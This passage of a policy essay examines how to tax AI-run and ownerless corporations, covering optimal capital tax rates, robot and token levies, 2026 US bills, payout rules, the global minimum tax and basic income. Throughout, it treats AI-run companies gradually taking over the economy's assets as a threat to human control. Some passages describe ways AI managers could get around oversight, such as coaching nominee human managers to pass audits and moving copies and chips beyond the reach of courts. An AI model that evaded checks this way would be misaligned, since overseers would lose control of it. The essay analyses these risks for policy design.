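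The tax now has to fall on capital, because the output never becomes anyone's wages or consumer spending. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting the rate to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more today leaves a smaller tree next year. They find that the best rate for people is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%.

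The 4% rate is higher than it sounds because it applies to existing capital as well as the year's new output, like the 4% asset tax described above. It also depends on an assumption about preferences that makes two opposing effects of fast growth cancel out exactly. Without it, people who knew that a fast-growing AI economy would make them richer later would want to take more now. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, with AI capital growing by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%.

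These rates maximize what people consume. They are not meant to limit what the AI entity owns, and Korinek and Lockwood say they leave aside taxes designed to steer behavior. At 4%, the entity's capital would still grow by about 15% a year in that example. People would live well but depend on a single payment from an entity they did not own, which is close to the comfortable disempowerment that Bales describes. The model also assumes that the entity pays and that the government can keep setting the rate.

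The two stages could overlap. An ownerless company that reinvests all its profit is already a small version of the second-stage entity, even while most people still earn wages. Korinek and Lockwood's advice on individual taxes allows for this overlap, since they would apply a robot tax only to robots that AI entities own. A legislature could likewise raise most of its revenue from consumption and use the register of AI-run corporations to apply a separate tax to profit retained by companies with no active human owner.

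### Land and other things in fixed supply

A tax on unimproved land discourages almost no economic activity because the supply of land is fixed. Korinek and Lockwood expect such taxes to become more useful as labor's share of income falls. They suggest extending them to other things that are scarce and hard to reproduce, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and unique datasets. The supply of some of these is not entirely fixed. A heavy tax on rare earths, for example, would discourage people from searching for new deposits.

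The cost of a land tax falls on whoever owns the land when the tax begins. Suppose a plot brings in $10,000 a year and buyers want a 5% return, so it sells for $200,000. A 50% tax on the rent leaves $5,000 a year, so the price drops to $100,000 and the present owner loses half the value. An AI-run company that buys the plot afterwards still earns 5% on its money, so the tax does little to slow it down. But if AI-run companies bid up the price of land, the tax gives the public a share of the gain. That would partly offset the harm Bales sees in companies buying up land.

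In principle, the same reasoning applies to monopoly profits, which could be large if a few companies dominate AI. But it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten investors each put $10 million into an AI company. Nine lose everything and the tenth gets back $150 million. Together the ten made only 50%, though the winner's gain of 1,400% looks like pure rent when viewed alone. If they had expected a tax of nearly 100% on the winner's gain, none would have invested.

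### Why economists advise against taxing machines

Robots and computers are inputs to production, and the standard case against taxing inputs comes from two 1971 papers by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that a government with a wide enough choice of taxes should never distort how businesses produce, even when all its other taxes are distorting.

Suppose, for example, that a bakery can make a loaf for $1.00 by machine or $1.10 by hand. If the government charges 20 cents a loaf for using the machine, the bakery switches to baking by hand. Customers pay $1.10, the government collects nothing, and every loaf uses an extra 10 cents' worth of resources. If the government instead puts a 10-cent tax on every loaf, however it is made, the bakery keeps the machine. Customers still pay $1.10, but the government collects 10 cents a loaf, which it can give to the baker who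 lost the job.

By this reasoning, taxing the chips or robots that AI-run companies use is a wasteful way to raise money. Korinek and Lockwood accept this for their first stage and would tax AI services only when a person buys them for private use. But an efficient token tax would then exempt every token that an AI-run company uses in its business.

The result holds only if the government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every type of labor. In practice, governments tax income, so two people who each earn $50,000 pay the same tax even if a robot is about to replace one of them and makes the other more productive. Economists have used this limitation to justify a modest robot tax.

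### How large a robot tax, and for how long

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy with routine and non-routine workers. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so cheaper robots widen the wage gap between the two groups. The government wants to help routine workers but sees only what people earn. If it supports low earners generously, a highly paid engineer could work a few hours a week, earn as little as a routine worker and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, which makes this less tempting and lets the government be more generous, but it also means the economy uses fewer robots than would be efficient.

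Workers in the model choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it afterwards. A robot tax helps older routine workers, who made their choice before robots became cheap, but it would weaken young people's incentive to learn something that robots can't do. In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax is therefore 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after, and zero once the older workers retire. Rebelo and colleagues point out that a government would find it hard to keep to this schedule, because every later decade would have routine workers it could help by bringing the tax back.

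Bill Gates has supported a robot tax to replace lost income tax. In this model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so the tax has a different purpose.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) reach similar numbers with a different method. Their formula uses other researchers' estimates of how much robots changed wages at different points on the US income scale between 1990 and 2007, rather than a model of how robots and workers divide up tasks. In their April 2022 draft, the best tax is 4.28% under their main assumptions and between about 3.8% and 6.4% under others. The published version gives a lower range, 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

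Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax can fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising, because each additional robot has less effect on relative wages. They applied the same formula to Chinese imports, which had affected American wages about as much as robots had, and found that the best tariff was only 0.07%. The tariff was so low because Americans spent much more on Chinese imports than on robots, so each dollar of imports did less to widen the wage gap. Spending on AI is already far larger than spending on industrial robots was in 2007, so the formula might give a smaller tax on AI than on robots, unless AI also has a much larger effect on relative wages.

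Both models are about machines that displace particular workers while other workers gain, which is a poor fit for AI managers. If AI mainly replaced executives, lawyers and engineers, it would narrow the wage gap, and the same reasoning would support a subsidy instead of a robot tax. If it replaced almost everyone, there would be no relative wages left to protect. Neither model includes the possibility that people lose control of companies, so a low tax rate from either one is not evidence that this risk is small.

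A tax of this size would do little to reduce that risk anyway. Even if the AI-run companies in the earlier example bought only robots, and the 5.1% tax never fell, their growth would drop from 20% to 19% a year. They would hold half of all assets less than two years later than they would without the tax.

### Does it matter that AI has no sense of leisure?

Arbel and colleagues suggest that taxes distort AIs' behavior less than people's because AIs may have no sense of leisure. A person who keeps half of each extra dollar may decide to go home early, but an AI with no sense of leisure would not have that reason to work less. They cite only a survey of research on human workers to support this suggestion.

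This is plausible as a claim about effort. An agent that chooses between a plan earning $100 and a plan earning $80 will prefer the first with or without a 50% profit tax, because $50 is still more than $40. Similarly, in the second stage of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the AI spends the same share of its resources on its own goals at any tax rate. But this result follows from the preferences they gave the AI, and they offer no evidence about real AI systems.

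AI agents can also have an equivalent of leisure, which is anything useful to their goals that the government doesn't tax. If a company's profit is taxable but its spending on the AI manager's own projects is not, a higher tax gives the manager a reason to spend more on those projects. Arbel and colleagues expect some owners to pay AI salaries, which would be spending of this kind.

The choice of tax base also affects how much an agent should work, because its time costs money even if it doesn't mind working. Suppose one more hour of work brings in $10 and uses $9.80 worth of compute. A 30% tax on profit leaves 14 cents of the 20-cent gain, so the agent should carry on. A tax of only 3% on revenue takes 30 cents, which turns the gain into a 10-cent loss, so the agent should stop.

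The larger problem is that people and funds, not AI agents, decide whether to pay for chips, buildings and new companies, and they care about returns after tax. Suppose investors can choose between an AI-run company that earns 10% a year and a human-run company that earns 8%. A 30% tax on only the AI-run company's profits reduces its return to 7%, so the investors choose the human-run company. The tax wouldn't make the AI agents work any less, but their company would lose the investment it needs to buy the chips they run on.

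So the leisure argument removes one objection to taxation, but taxing capital still discourages investment. That is a drawback if the tax is meant to raise revenue, but it may be an advantage if legislators want AI-run companies to grow more slowly. An ownerless company that has already paid for its first chips has no investors to discourage, so a tax on its profit slows its growth by leaving it less to reinvest.

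### What falling prices do to a compute levy

Computing is an attractive thing to tax because AI-run companies cannot operate without it and AI developers already measure it. They bill large customers by the token, a unit of text that may be a word or part of one. The difficulty is that computing gets cheaper extremely quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

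Suppose a company needs 10 million tokens for a batch of work, at $10 per million, so the work costs $100. One country charges a fixed 20 cents per million tokens, and another charges 2% of the price. Both collect $2 to begin with. If the price per token then falls 13-fold a year and the work still takes 10 million tokens, the two levies soon look very different:

| Year | Cost of the work before tax | Fixed levy | Fixed levy as a share of cost | 2% levy |
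|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $2.00 | 2% | $2.00 |
| 1 | $7.69 | $2.00 | 26% | 15 cents |
| 2 | 59 cents | $2.00 | 338% | 1.2 cents |
| 3 | 4.6 cents | $2.00 | about 4,400% | 0.1 cents |

By the third year, the fixed levy is 44 times the cost of the computing, and companies have no reason to use AI for anything worth less than $2. The percentage levy never becomes a burden, but each year it raises only a thirteenth of what it raised the year before on the same work. To keep its revenue steady, the second country would need companies to buy 13 times as much work each year as they did the year before.

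If the savings came instead from better models that needed a thirteenth as many tokens each year, with the price per token unchanged, the fixed levy would fall along with the cost and stay at 2% of it. With the savings split evenly between the two causes, the levy would reach 26% in year 2 and 94% in year 3. A legislature setting a fixed levy therefore has to guess which kind of progress will happen.

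Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of ability, so companies that keep moving to the newest models will not see their bills fall nearly so fast. Total spending on computing may well rise. A percentage levy is safer for revenue because it follows that spending. A fixed levy also falls unevenly across models. At 20 cents per million tokens, it adds 1% to the price of a model that costs $20 per million and doubles the price of one that costs 20 cents, so it would push customers towards the most expensive models.

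Neither version distinguishes an AI-run company from a hospital that uses AI to read scans. If computing made up a fifth of an AI-run company's costs, a 2% levy on computing would raise its total costs by 0.4%. A levy high enough to restrain the company would also hurt every human-run competitor that used the same models.

### Proposals in 2026

In August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to tax major AI companies. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would pay either 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever is greater. These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises above that level. Casar argued in The American Prospect that the tax is practical because AI companies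 already track usage to bill for it.

Both charges are percentages, so falling prices would not turn them into a ban. The link to unemployment suits a tax meant to pay for jobs. But unemployment would be a poor guide to human control, because it could be low while AI systems took over the management of companies. According to the U.S. Congress text, the bill was referred to the House Committee on Education and Workforce and the House Committee on Ways and Means.

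Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September, would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026). Leahey (2026), writing for Bloomberg Tax, found the bill's unit of measurement odd. The bill sets a price on computational processing but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data, which is about 10,000 characters of plain English text, or several pages. The size of the data is a weak measure of how much AI a company uses, because a small model and a very large one can process the same page with enormously different amounts of computing.

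Other proposals target data centers. Senator Ron Wyden wants to change their tax treatment and add an excise tax, and Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax on AI companies partly on the energy their data centers consume. An energy tax is harder to avoid by redefining a token. It also rewards efficiency, so as chips improved, a company could run many more AI agents on the same electricity without paying more tax.

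Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is the most radical of these, and the only one that would transfer ownership. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). In theory, a one-time tax on existing wealth is highly efficient, because investors can't undo investments they have already made. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless set such taxes aside as impractical, because they look like expropriation and investors may expect the government to repeat them. Shares can carry votes, so this tax could give the public some power over a company as well as money from it. However, the bill would not reach an AI-run company that only rents AI models, since its targets, according to Osmonbekov, are the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

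Support from the industry is patchy. Gates called in August for taxes on tokens and robots, arguing that the present system encourages employers to replace people with machines. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% token tax. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership.

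Most of the 34 options in Ramzanali's catalogue apply to data centers, chips, data or AI products. Four of the options are automation taxes on employers, including a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. These would miss many AI-run companies. An old insurance company that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI would owe a layoff tax, but a new AI-run insurer that took its customers would owe nothing because it never had clerks to lay off. A tax meant to protect workers could therefore speed up the shift from human-run companies to AI-run ones.

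## Setting the rate and collecting the tax

The right tax rate for AI-run corporations depends on what the tax is for. Replacing the wage taxes that governments lose to automation might require raising the tax on all profits by a few percentage points. Stopping AI-run companies from increasing their share of the economy's assets could require taxing away most of what they earn. Companies will look for ways to avoid paying at any of these rates.

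### How the aim determines the rate

When AI replaces a worker, some income once paid as wages becomes profit, which governments usually tax more lightly. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average tax rate in the European Union at 37.0% on labor income and 19.6% on capital income. At those rates, governments lose €17.40 in tax for each €100 that moves from wages to profit. To recover that loss from the shifted profit alone, they would have to tax it at 37%.

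The tax increase is much smaller if it applies to all capital income. Labor now receives about 52% of the value the EU economy produces. If that fell to 42%, governments would lose tax revenue equal to about 1.7% of the value produced. Capital would then receive 58%, so raising the tax on all capital income by 3 points, to 22.6%, would replace that revenue.

Economic growth might not fill the gap in government revenue. In the main scenario that Bastani and colleagues model, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in private business and another 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. But tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy, so if public services expand in line with demand, government deficits worsen by nearly 1% of output. If governments freeze services at today's level, deficits shrink by 1.5% of output. But when foreign investors supply all the new capital,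 deficits worsen even with frozen services, because profit paid abroad escapes consumption taxes and sometimes taxes on capital too. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment, which would add to the cost.

If the tax is meant to fund payments to people, its rate must equal the cost of the payments divided by the profit available to tax. Suppose the payments cost 3% of national income. If AI-run companies' profits were 30% of national income, a 10% tax would cover the cost. If their profits were 5%, the tax would have to be 60%, and if they were 2%, even a 100% tax would fall short. A government that wanted to start payments before these profits had grown would therefore need money from elsewhere.

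### How payouts can do the work of a tax

Limiting the companies' share of assets takes the highest rates. The earlier growth formula, r(1 − t)(1 − d), shows how high they have to be. With a 20% return, 3% growth in all other assets and a starting share of 1%, AI-run companies pass half of all assets after this many years:

| Tax on profit | Companies pay out nothing | Companies pay out half of after-tax profit |
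|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 |
| 21% | 39 | 99 |
| 50% | 70 | about 240 |
| 70% | 160 | Never; the share stays at 1% |
| 85% | Never; the share stays at 1% | Never; the share shrinks |

On its own, a 21% tax, the current US rate, delays the rise in the companies' share of the economy by only nine years. Their share stays constant if they keep 15% of their profit, because a 20% return then adds 3% to their capital, which matches the economy's growth. That requires an 85% tax if they pay out nothing, or a 70% tax if they pay out half of their after-tax profit.

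Compulsory payouts to owners can limit a company's growth in the same way as tax, while leaving investors a reason to start the company. A legislature could keep the 21% tax rate and require companies to pay out 81% of their after-tax profit. Out of every $100 of profit, the state would get $21, the owners $64 and the company $15. An 85% tax would also leave the company $15, but the other $85 would go to the state. An investor would be unlikely to start a company whose 20% return fell to 3% after tax, but might well start one that earned 15.8% after tax and had to pay most of it out.

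American real estate investment trusts, companies that own rental property or mortgages, already work under a similar rule. They must pay out at least 90% of their taxable income each year, and in return they owe little or no corporate income tax. Many have still grown large by selling new shares. An AI-run company could do the same, but its manager would have to persuade investors to buy the shares, whereas a company that keeps its profit can expand without asking anyone.

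The rule works only if the money reaches people. An AI-run company owned by another AI-run company could pay out 81% of its profit every year and keep all the money within the group, so the law should count only payments to human owners or to funds that human trustees control. An ownerless company would have to pay the 85% tax instead. Companies could also get around the rule by borrowing. If a company paid $64 to its owners and borrowed $64 from a bank, it could expand as fast as if it had paid nothing, at least until lenders became reluctant to lend more. A payout rule would therefore also need a limit on debt.

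Owners may also reinvest their dividends, which the formula ignores. Suppose companies pay 21% tax and pay out half of the remainder, but their owners put 60% of those dividends into new AI-run companies. Only a fifth of after-tax profit then leaves the AI-run sector, and AI-run companies hold half of all assets after about 51 years instead of 99. The rich tend to save a large part of their income, so 60% may be plausible if a few people own most of the companies. If an AI-managed fund reinvested the dividends automatically, no person would have to choose the new investments.

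The model also assumes that other assets grow at 3% wherever the tax and dividends go, but they would grow faster if households or the state invested some of that money in human-run companies. It leaves out any price increases that companies might use to recover the tax. The tax rate that holds the share constant depends on the return, which nobody knows in advance. If AI-run companies paid no dividends, a 70% tax would be enough at a 10% return, but a 30% return would require a 90% tax. A legislature could instead start with a moderate rate that rose automatically with the companies' measured share of assets, much as the rates in Representative Casar's bill rise with unemployment.

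A high rate also conflicts with raising money. In the example, an 85% tax brings in four times as much as a 21% tax in the first year. But the companies grow much faster under the lower rate, so the lower rate brings in more each year from about year 12, and eight times as much by year 30. By then, the companies hold a quarter of all assets under the lower rate and still 1% under the higher rate. A finance ministry that cares only about revenue will therefore prefer the rate that lets AI-run companies become a large part of the economy.

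### How companies could avoid the tax

All the usual methods of avoiding tax reduce revenue, but they affect human control in different ways:

| Method | Effect on revenue | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a human manager in name only | Falls, mostly because large companies stop paying | Falls, because official figures hide how many companies AI runs |
| Splitting into small companies | Falls, unless the tax office combines them | Mixed; each company is easier to close, but the group grows faster |
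| Shifting profit to a related company abroad | Falls at home and may rise slightly abroad | Falls, because untaxed profit pays for growth out of reach of local courts |
| Moving compute abroad | A levy on local computing collects nothing; a profit tax may be unaffected | Falls, because local courts can't seize the chips |

Hiring a nominal manager is probably the easiest way to avoid the tax. If AI-run companies pay an extra 30% of their profit in tax, and a person will sign whatever the AI system recommends for $150,000 a year, hiring that person saves money for any company with a profit above $500,000. A company with a profit of $5 million would save $1.35 million a year. The tax would then fall mainly on companies too small to save money by hiring a manager. The official share of AI-run companies would drop, and legislators might conclude that the tax was working.

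The law often requires little of such a person. Indian law, for example, requires a limited liability partnership to designate human partners, but LoPucki points out that their statutory duties amount to filing documents and paying penalties. A tax office could instead look at how companies make decisions. It could choose 50 large contracts at random, ask the manager to explain each one, and presume the company is AI-run if the manager can't. That would catch nominees who don't prepare, but the company's AI system could coach those willing to learn before the interview.

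Taxing each owner's companies on their combined profit stops an owner from lowering the tax simply by splitting a company, but companies can act as one group without sharing an owner. Fifty companies with 50 owners could all use the same AI manager and sign long contracts to buy only from one another. To catch them, the law would have to treat a shared manager as a sign of common control. That rule could wrongly group thousands of unrelated shops that merely rent the same popular AI model.

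Multinational groups have long shifted profit through the prices that related companies charge one another. Suppose an AI-run company earns $10 million in a country with a 21% profit tax and pays an $8 million software license fee to a sister company in a country with no profit tax. Its taxable profit falls to $2 million and its tax bill falls from $2.1 million to $420,000, so the group's effective tax rate is 4.2%. If every AI-run company did this, they would together hold half of all assets after about 32 years instead of 39, and the tax would have delayed that point by only two years.

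Tax offices usually respond by asking what an unrelated company would have paid for the same thing. This works for wheat or steel, but an AI system trained on one company's records may have no equivalent on the market. Some countries also tax companies according to where their managers make decisions. An AI manager doesn't need a single location, since its copies can run in several countries at once and be moved as easily as any other file.

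Taxes on computing or electricity give AI companies a reason to move their machines. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) warns that companies may look for the places with the lowest taxes and move computation abroad. A country could protect its revenue by taxing AI services where customers buy them, as many countries already do with foreign streaming subscriptions, but this would not keep the chips within the court's power.

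### A special tax or a general one

A special tax on AI-run companies needs a legal test for which companies it covers. Faivre and Cen describe how hard it is to define "AI-ness" even for something as measurable as electricity. They ask whether the electricity that runs a search engine counts as AI-related if the search results later help train AI models. A legislature would also have to decide whether to tax the developer, the company using the AI system or the owner of the data center.

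*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes measuring AI's contribution task by task. Each AI system would have a digital passport recording its activity, and a ledger would divide the value of every task among labor, software, robots, data and capital. The company that benefited would owe the tax, so the AI system wouldn't need legal personhood. The paper rejects simple robot taxes and argues that an ordinary profit tax can't show where value came from. But value is hard to divide when the work needs both a person and a machine. If a surgeon and a robot earn a hospital $10,000 for an operation that neither could do alone, any split is partly arbitrary, and the hospital will prefer the split with the lowest tax.

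A general tax on all companies does not require deciding which ones are AI-run, so a company could not lower its tax by appointing a nominal human manager. At moderate rates, it would also slow the growth of the AI-run share almost as much as a tax on AI-run companies alone. Suppose the 21% tax in the example applied to every company, and other assets' 3% growth came entirely from reinvested profit. Growth in those assets would fall to about 2.4%, and AI-run companies would reach half of all assets after about 37 years, instead of 39 under the narrower tax. The general tax would raise far more money at first, because human-run companies start with 99% of the assets. But no flat rate below 100% could hold the AI-run share constant, because the tax would reduce every company's growth by the same proportion.

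A general tax could still take a larger share from fast-growing companies. For example, a government could exempt the first 5% of every company's return and take half of anything above it. A human-run company earning 8% would keep 6.5%, and an AI-run company earning 20% would keep 12.5%, so the gap between them would shrink from 12 percentage points to 6. A human-run drugmaker that earned 20% would also pay the tax, while an AI-run grocer that earned 4% would not. Exempting the grocer matters little if the aim is to limit growth, because a company that earns 4% isn't about to take over the economy. A tax on growth may therefore not require the government to identify which companies are AI-run, as closing a sector to them still does.

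Taxes can also be easier to pass than other rules. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while other laws often need a larger majority in the Senate. Congress could therefore change the rate relatively quickly if AI-run companies grew faster than expected, though a later majority could cut it just as quickly.

### The global minimum tax

The most ambitious attempt to limit profit shifting is the 15% global minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. It took effect in the first countries in 2024. If a multinational group's tax in a country comes to less than 15% of its profit there, a top-up tax makes up the difference. The country where the group earned the profit can collect the top-up first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country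 can collect it, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

The tax applies only to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two of the last four years, according to *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024). A network of AI-run companies with no common parent could grow very large while each company stayed far below that threshold. If the tax did reach every AI-run company in the example, and each paid exactly 15% of its profit, they would hold half of all assets after about 36 years, six years later than with no tax.

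A group can exclude part of its profit from the top-up, based on what it spends on staff and the value of its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines. The exclusion spares some of the profit from real activity in a low-tax country, and a company with no staff gets less of it. Suppose the exclusion is 5% of payroll plus 5% of tangible assets, and three companies each earn €100 million in a country with no profit tax:

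| Company | Payroll | Tangible assets | Excluded profit | Top-up tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run manufacturer | €400 million | €600 million | €50 million | €7.5 million |
| AI-run company that owns its data centers | None | €600 million | €30 million | €10.5 million |
| AI-run company that buys computing as a service | None | None | None | €15 million |

The minimum tax therefore already charges a company without employees more than a similar company with many, regardless of who manages them. The difference is too small to restrain a company earning 20% a year. The tax also gives an AI-run group a reason to own its chips and keep them in the same low-tax country as its profits, where courts in other countries would have trouble seizing them.

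In January 2026, countries agreed to exempt groups with a US parent from the top-up taxes that a parent's country or a third country would collect, on the grounds that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits enough (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors*, 2026). The exemption covers financial years starting in 2026 or later, and no other country's system had qualified by January 5, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). A country can still charge its own top-up on profits that an American group earns there. But if a low-tax country chooses not to, no other country can use the minimum tax to make up the difference.

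The exemption matters for AI-run companies because several of the leading AI developers are American, and an AI-run group could choose to have an American parent. Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (2026) quotes a draft European Parliament committee report that finds the exemption puts European groups at a disadvantage. If that disadvantage leads other governments to demand their own exemptions, the minimum tax could apply to far fewer groups.

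Most of the evidence that the tax reduces profit shifting consists of projections, including two studies done before there were results to measure. An OECD paper, *The global minimum tax and the taxation of MNE profit*, forecast that the tax would substantially reduce both the incentive to shift profits and the amount of profit taxed at low rates. In *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting*, Boukal, Janský and Palanský (2025) used tax returns and other records for all multinationals active in Slovakia and found that the tax could reduce profit shifting by most of these companies.

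In July 2026, the OECD (2026) published a first analysis of what companies did after the tax began, using their consolidated accounts for 2024. These accounts combine a group's results across all countries, so they are a better guide to how much tax it paid overall than to where it reported its profits. A single year is also too short to show whether companies have restructured, and 2024 was before the American exemption.

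Critics of the global minimum tax disagree about whether profit shifting was rising or falling before the tax. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* states that global profit shifting fell over the past decade and that only about 55 of the original 140 jurisdictions have started to apply the tax. The Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland’s GDP to Trump’s tax conquest* states that American companies doubled their profit shifting after the 2017 US tax reform, and that this shifting costs the EU €14 billion a year. Cato opposes the minimum tax and the Tax Justice Network campaigns for tougher rules, so neither is a neutral source. Both claims could be true if companies from other countries shifted much less profit.

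Governments have also found new ways to compete. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, find that low-tax countries are turning to incentives tied to real activity and to special regimes that fit the minimum tax rules. They expect the minimum tax to change the form of tax competition but not to end it. Countries could compete for AI-run companies by subsidizing data centers. Koch, Rehrl and Spengel's *More Is Not Always Better* reviews the EU's wider rules against tax avoidance and finds that they closed some channels for profit shifting but seem to have raised little extra revenue relative to the complexity and cost they added.

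### Would charter competition defeat the rules?

Governments compete for company registrations as well as for profits. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki argues that this charter competition makes it virtually impossible for any government to restrict companies controlled by algorithms. A company can register anywhere and do business almost anywhere else, while the law of the place where it registered still governs who may control it and what it must disclose. Registrations bring governments billions of dollars a year. If companies prefer to have no restrictions and can choose which government regulates them, they will register where the restrictions are fewest.

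Companies can easily move their registration to another jurisdiction. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies both enter and leave by at least one legal method, such as merging into a new company abroad. Only Japan and China allowed neither. None of the methods requires a company to move its staff, customers or machines. Delaware and Nevada let a foreign company register with them while it stays registered at home, so it can leave quickly if its home government becomes hostile.

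Bayern had suggested that legislatures could easily amend their laws if they disliked ownerless companies. LoPucki replied that legislatures don't want to lose sales or look unfriendly to business, and that founders would buy the company they wanted from another government. LoPucki cited a bill that would have made American companies disclose their real owners. It had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and one forecast in 2016 gave it a 1% chance of passing.

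Later events support both sides. Congress eventually required disclosure, which LoPucki's argument had made seem unlikely, but the Treasury's exemption undid most of that requirement. Competition did not stop Wyoming from requiring human control of DAOs, but founders could use Tennessee's looser law instead. Argentina's bill is meant to attract such founders. The Next Web reports that the Argentine government has a separate package of incentives for large data centers.

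Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful, though they expect that AI-run companies will eventually need international rules, perhaps modeled on the Basel Accords, which set common standards for banks. Until then, they argue, large jurisdictions that act alone would give others strong incentives to follow. A company will accept American registration rules if it would otherwise lose its American customers. The argument is strongest for countries with large markets, and the global minimum tax shows its limits. More than 50 jurisdictions began to apply the tax, but the United States, which had the most bargaining power, obtained an exemption for its own companies.

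LoPucki also concedes that a government can seize whatever assets a foreign company keeps within its borders, and can make compliance with its rules a condition of doing business there. This matters more for taxes than for company law. LoPucki objects that governments have rarely used these powers to control how foreign companies govern themselves, and that treaties often limit their ability to do so. For example, the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark, even though its founders had used a British company to avoid Danish minimum capital rules.

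But governments routinely tax foreign companies. A Delaware company that runs a café in Stockholm owes Swedish tax on the café's profit, and would still owe it after moving its registration to Nevada. Charter competition therefore threatens rules about who may own or manage a company much more than it threatens taxes on what the company earns or sells in a country. It can still weaken those taxes by hiding who owns a company. Sweden can count the coffees the café sells, but it may have to rely on a foreign registry to learn whether the same person owns 50 other cafés and should pay tax on their combined profit.

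## Distributing the proceeds

A government can pass on the gains from AI-run corporations by paying people money or by giving them ownership. Whoever makes the payments can reduce or stop them, while a share is a claim on the company itself and can carry votes to elect directors. Arbel and colleagues name only payments: support for people who lose their jobs to automation, a wage top-up such as the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and a universal basic income. These could keep people comfortable, but they wouldn't give anyone a new way to direct a company.

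| Form | Who receives it | Cost in the United States | Say over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to displaced workers | People who can show that automation cost them a job | $150 billion a year for 5 million people at $30,000 each | None |
| EITC | People with low earnings, mainly parents | About $64 billion a year at present | None |
| Universal basic income | Every adult | $3.24 trillion a year at $1,000 a month | None |
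| Public wealth fund | Everyone, if it pays equal dividends | Mainly the cost of acquiring the shares | Trustees vote on the public's behalf |
| Shares for citizens | Everyone who gets an account | Mainly the cost of acquiring the shares | Holders vote, if their shares carry votes |

### Payments that depend on a job

Payments to displaced workers cost less than a basic income because they go to fewer people. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that matches policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, it includes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If a clerk who earned $60,000 found work at $40,000, a scheme covering half the loss would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. American evidence suggests that such schemes pay for themselves by getting people back to work, which reduces spending on unemployment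 benefits and raises income tax revenue, but Canadian and German studies are less encouraging.

If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic's priority would be to let people receive unemployment insurance for longer. It cites research finding that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work.

Deciding who counts as displaced is harder. A graduate who never gets a first job has no lost wage to insure. If a human-run insurer fails because an AI-run rival took its customers, its clerks lose their jobs to AI even though their employer never automated anything. Anthropic would avoid part of this problem by also supporting new entrants who have looked for work without success. If unemployment lasted for years, Anthropic would move benefits toward a common floor, because payments based on old wages would become harder to justify.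 The scheme would then resemble a basic income for people without jobs.

The EITC has the opposite gap, because it pays nothing to people without earnings, including those whose jobs had disappeared. For 2026 it gives a worker with three or more children up to $8,231, but a worker without children at most $664. If AI pushed down wages but left most people employed, the credit would help, although employers could capture some of the money by paying less. It might also keep more people in work, but workers whom a company employs only because the state tops up their wages have little power to threaten a strike.

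### What a tax on profit could pay each adult

A universal basic income avoids these questions by paying everyone, which makes it expensive. In 2025 the United States had about 270 million adults, by Census Bureau estimates, and its companies earned roughly $4 trillion before tax, by those of the Bureau of Economic Analysis. If AI-run companies earned a share *a* of that profit and paid an additional tax at rate *t*, the annual payment per adult would be

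$4 trillion × *a* × *t* / 270 million

| AI-run companies' share of profit | 10% tax | 30% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 | $44 | $74 |
| 10% | $148 | $444 | $741 |
| 50% | $741 | $2,222 | $3,704 |
| 100% | $1,481 | $4,444 | $7,407 |

These figures don't account for companies avoiding the tax or investing less because of it. Even without those effects, funding a payment of $1,000 a month would take 81% of all corporate profit, on top of existing taxes.

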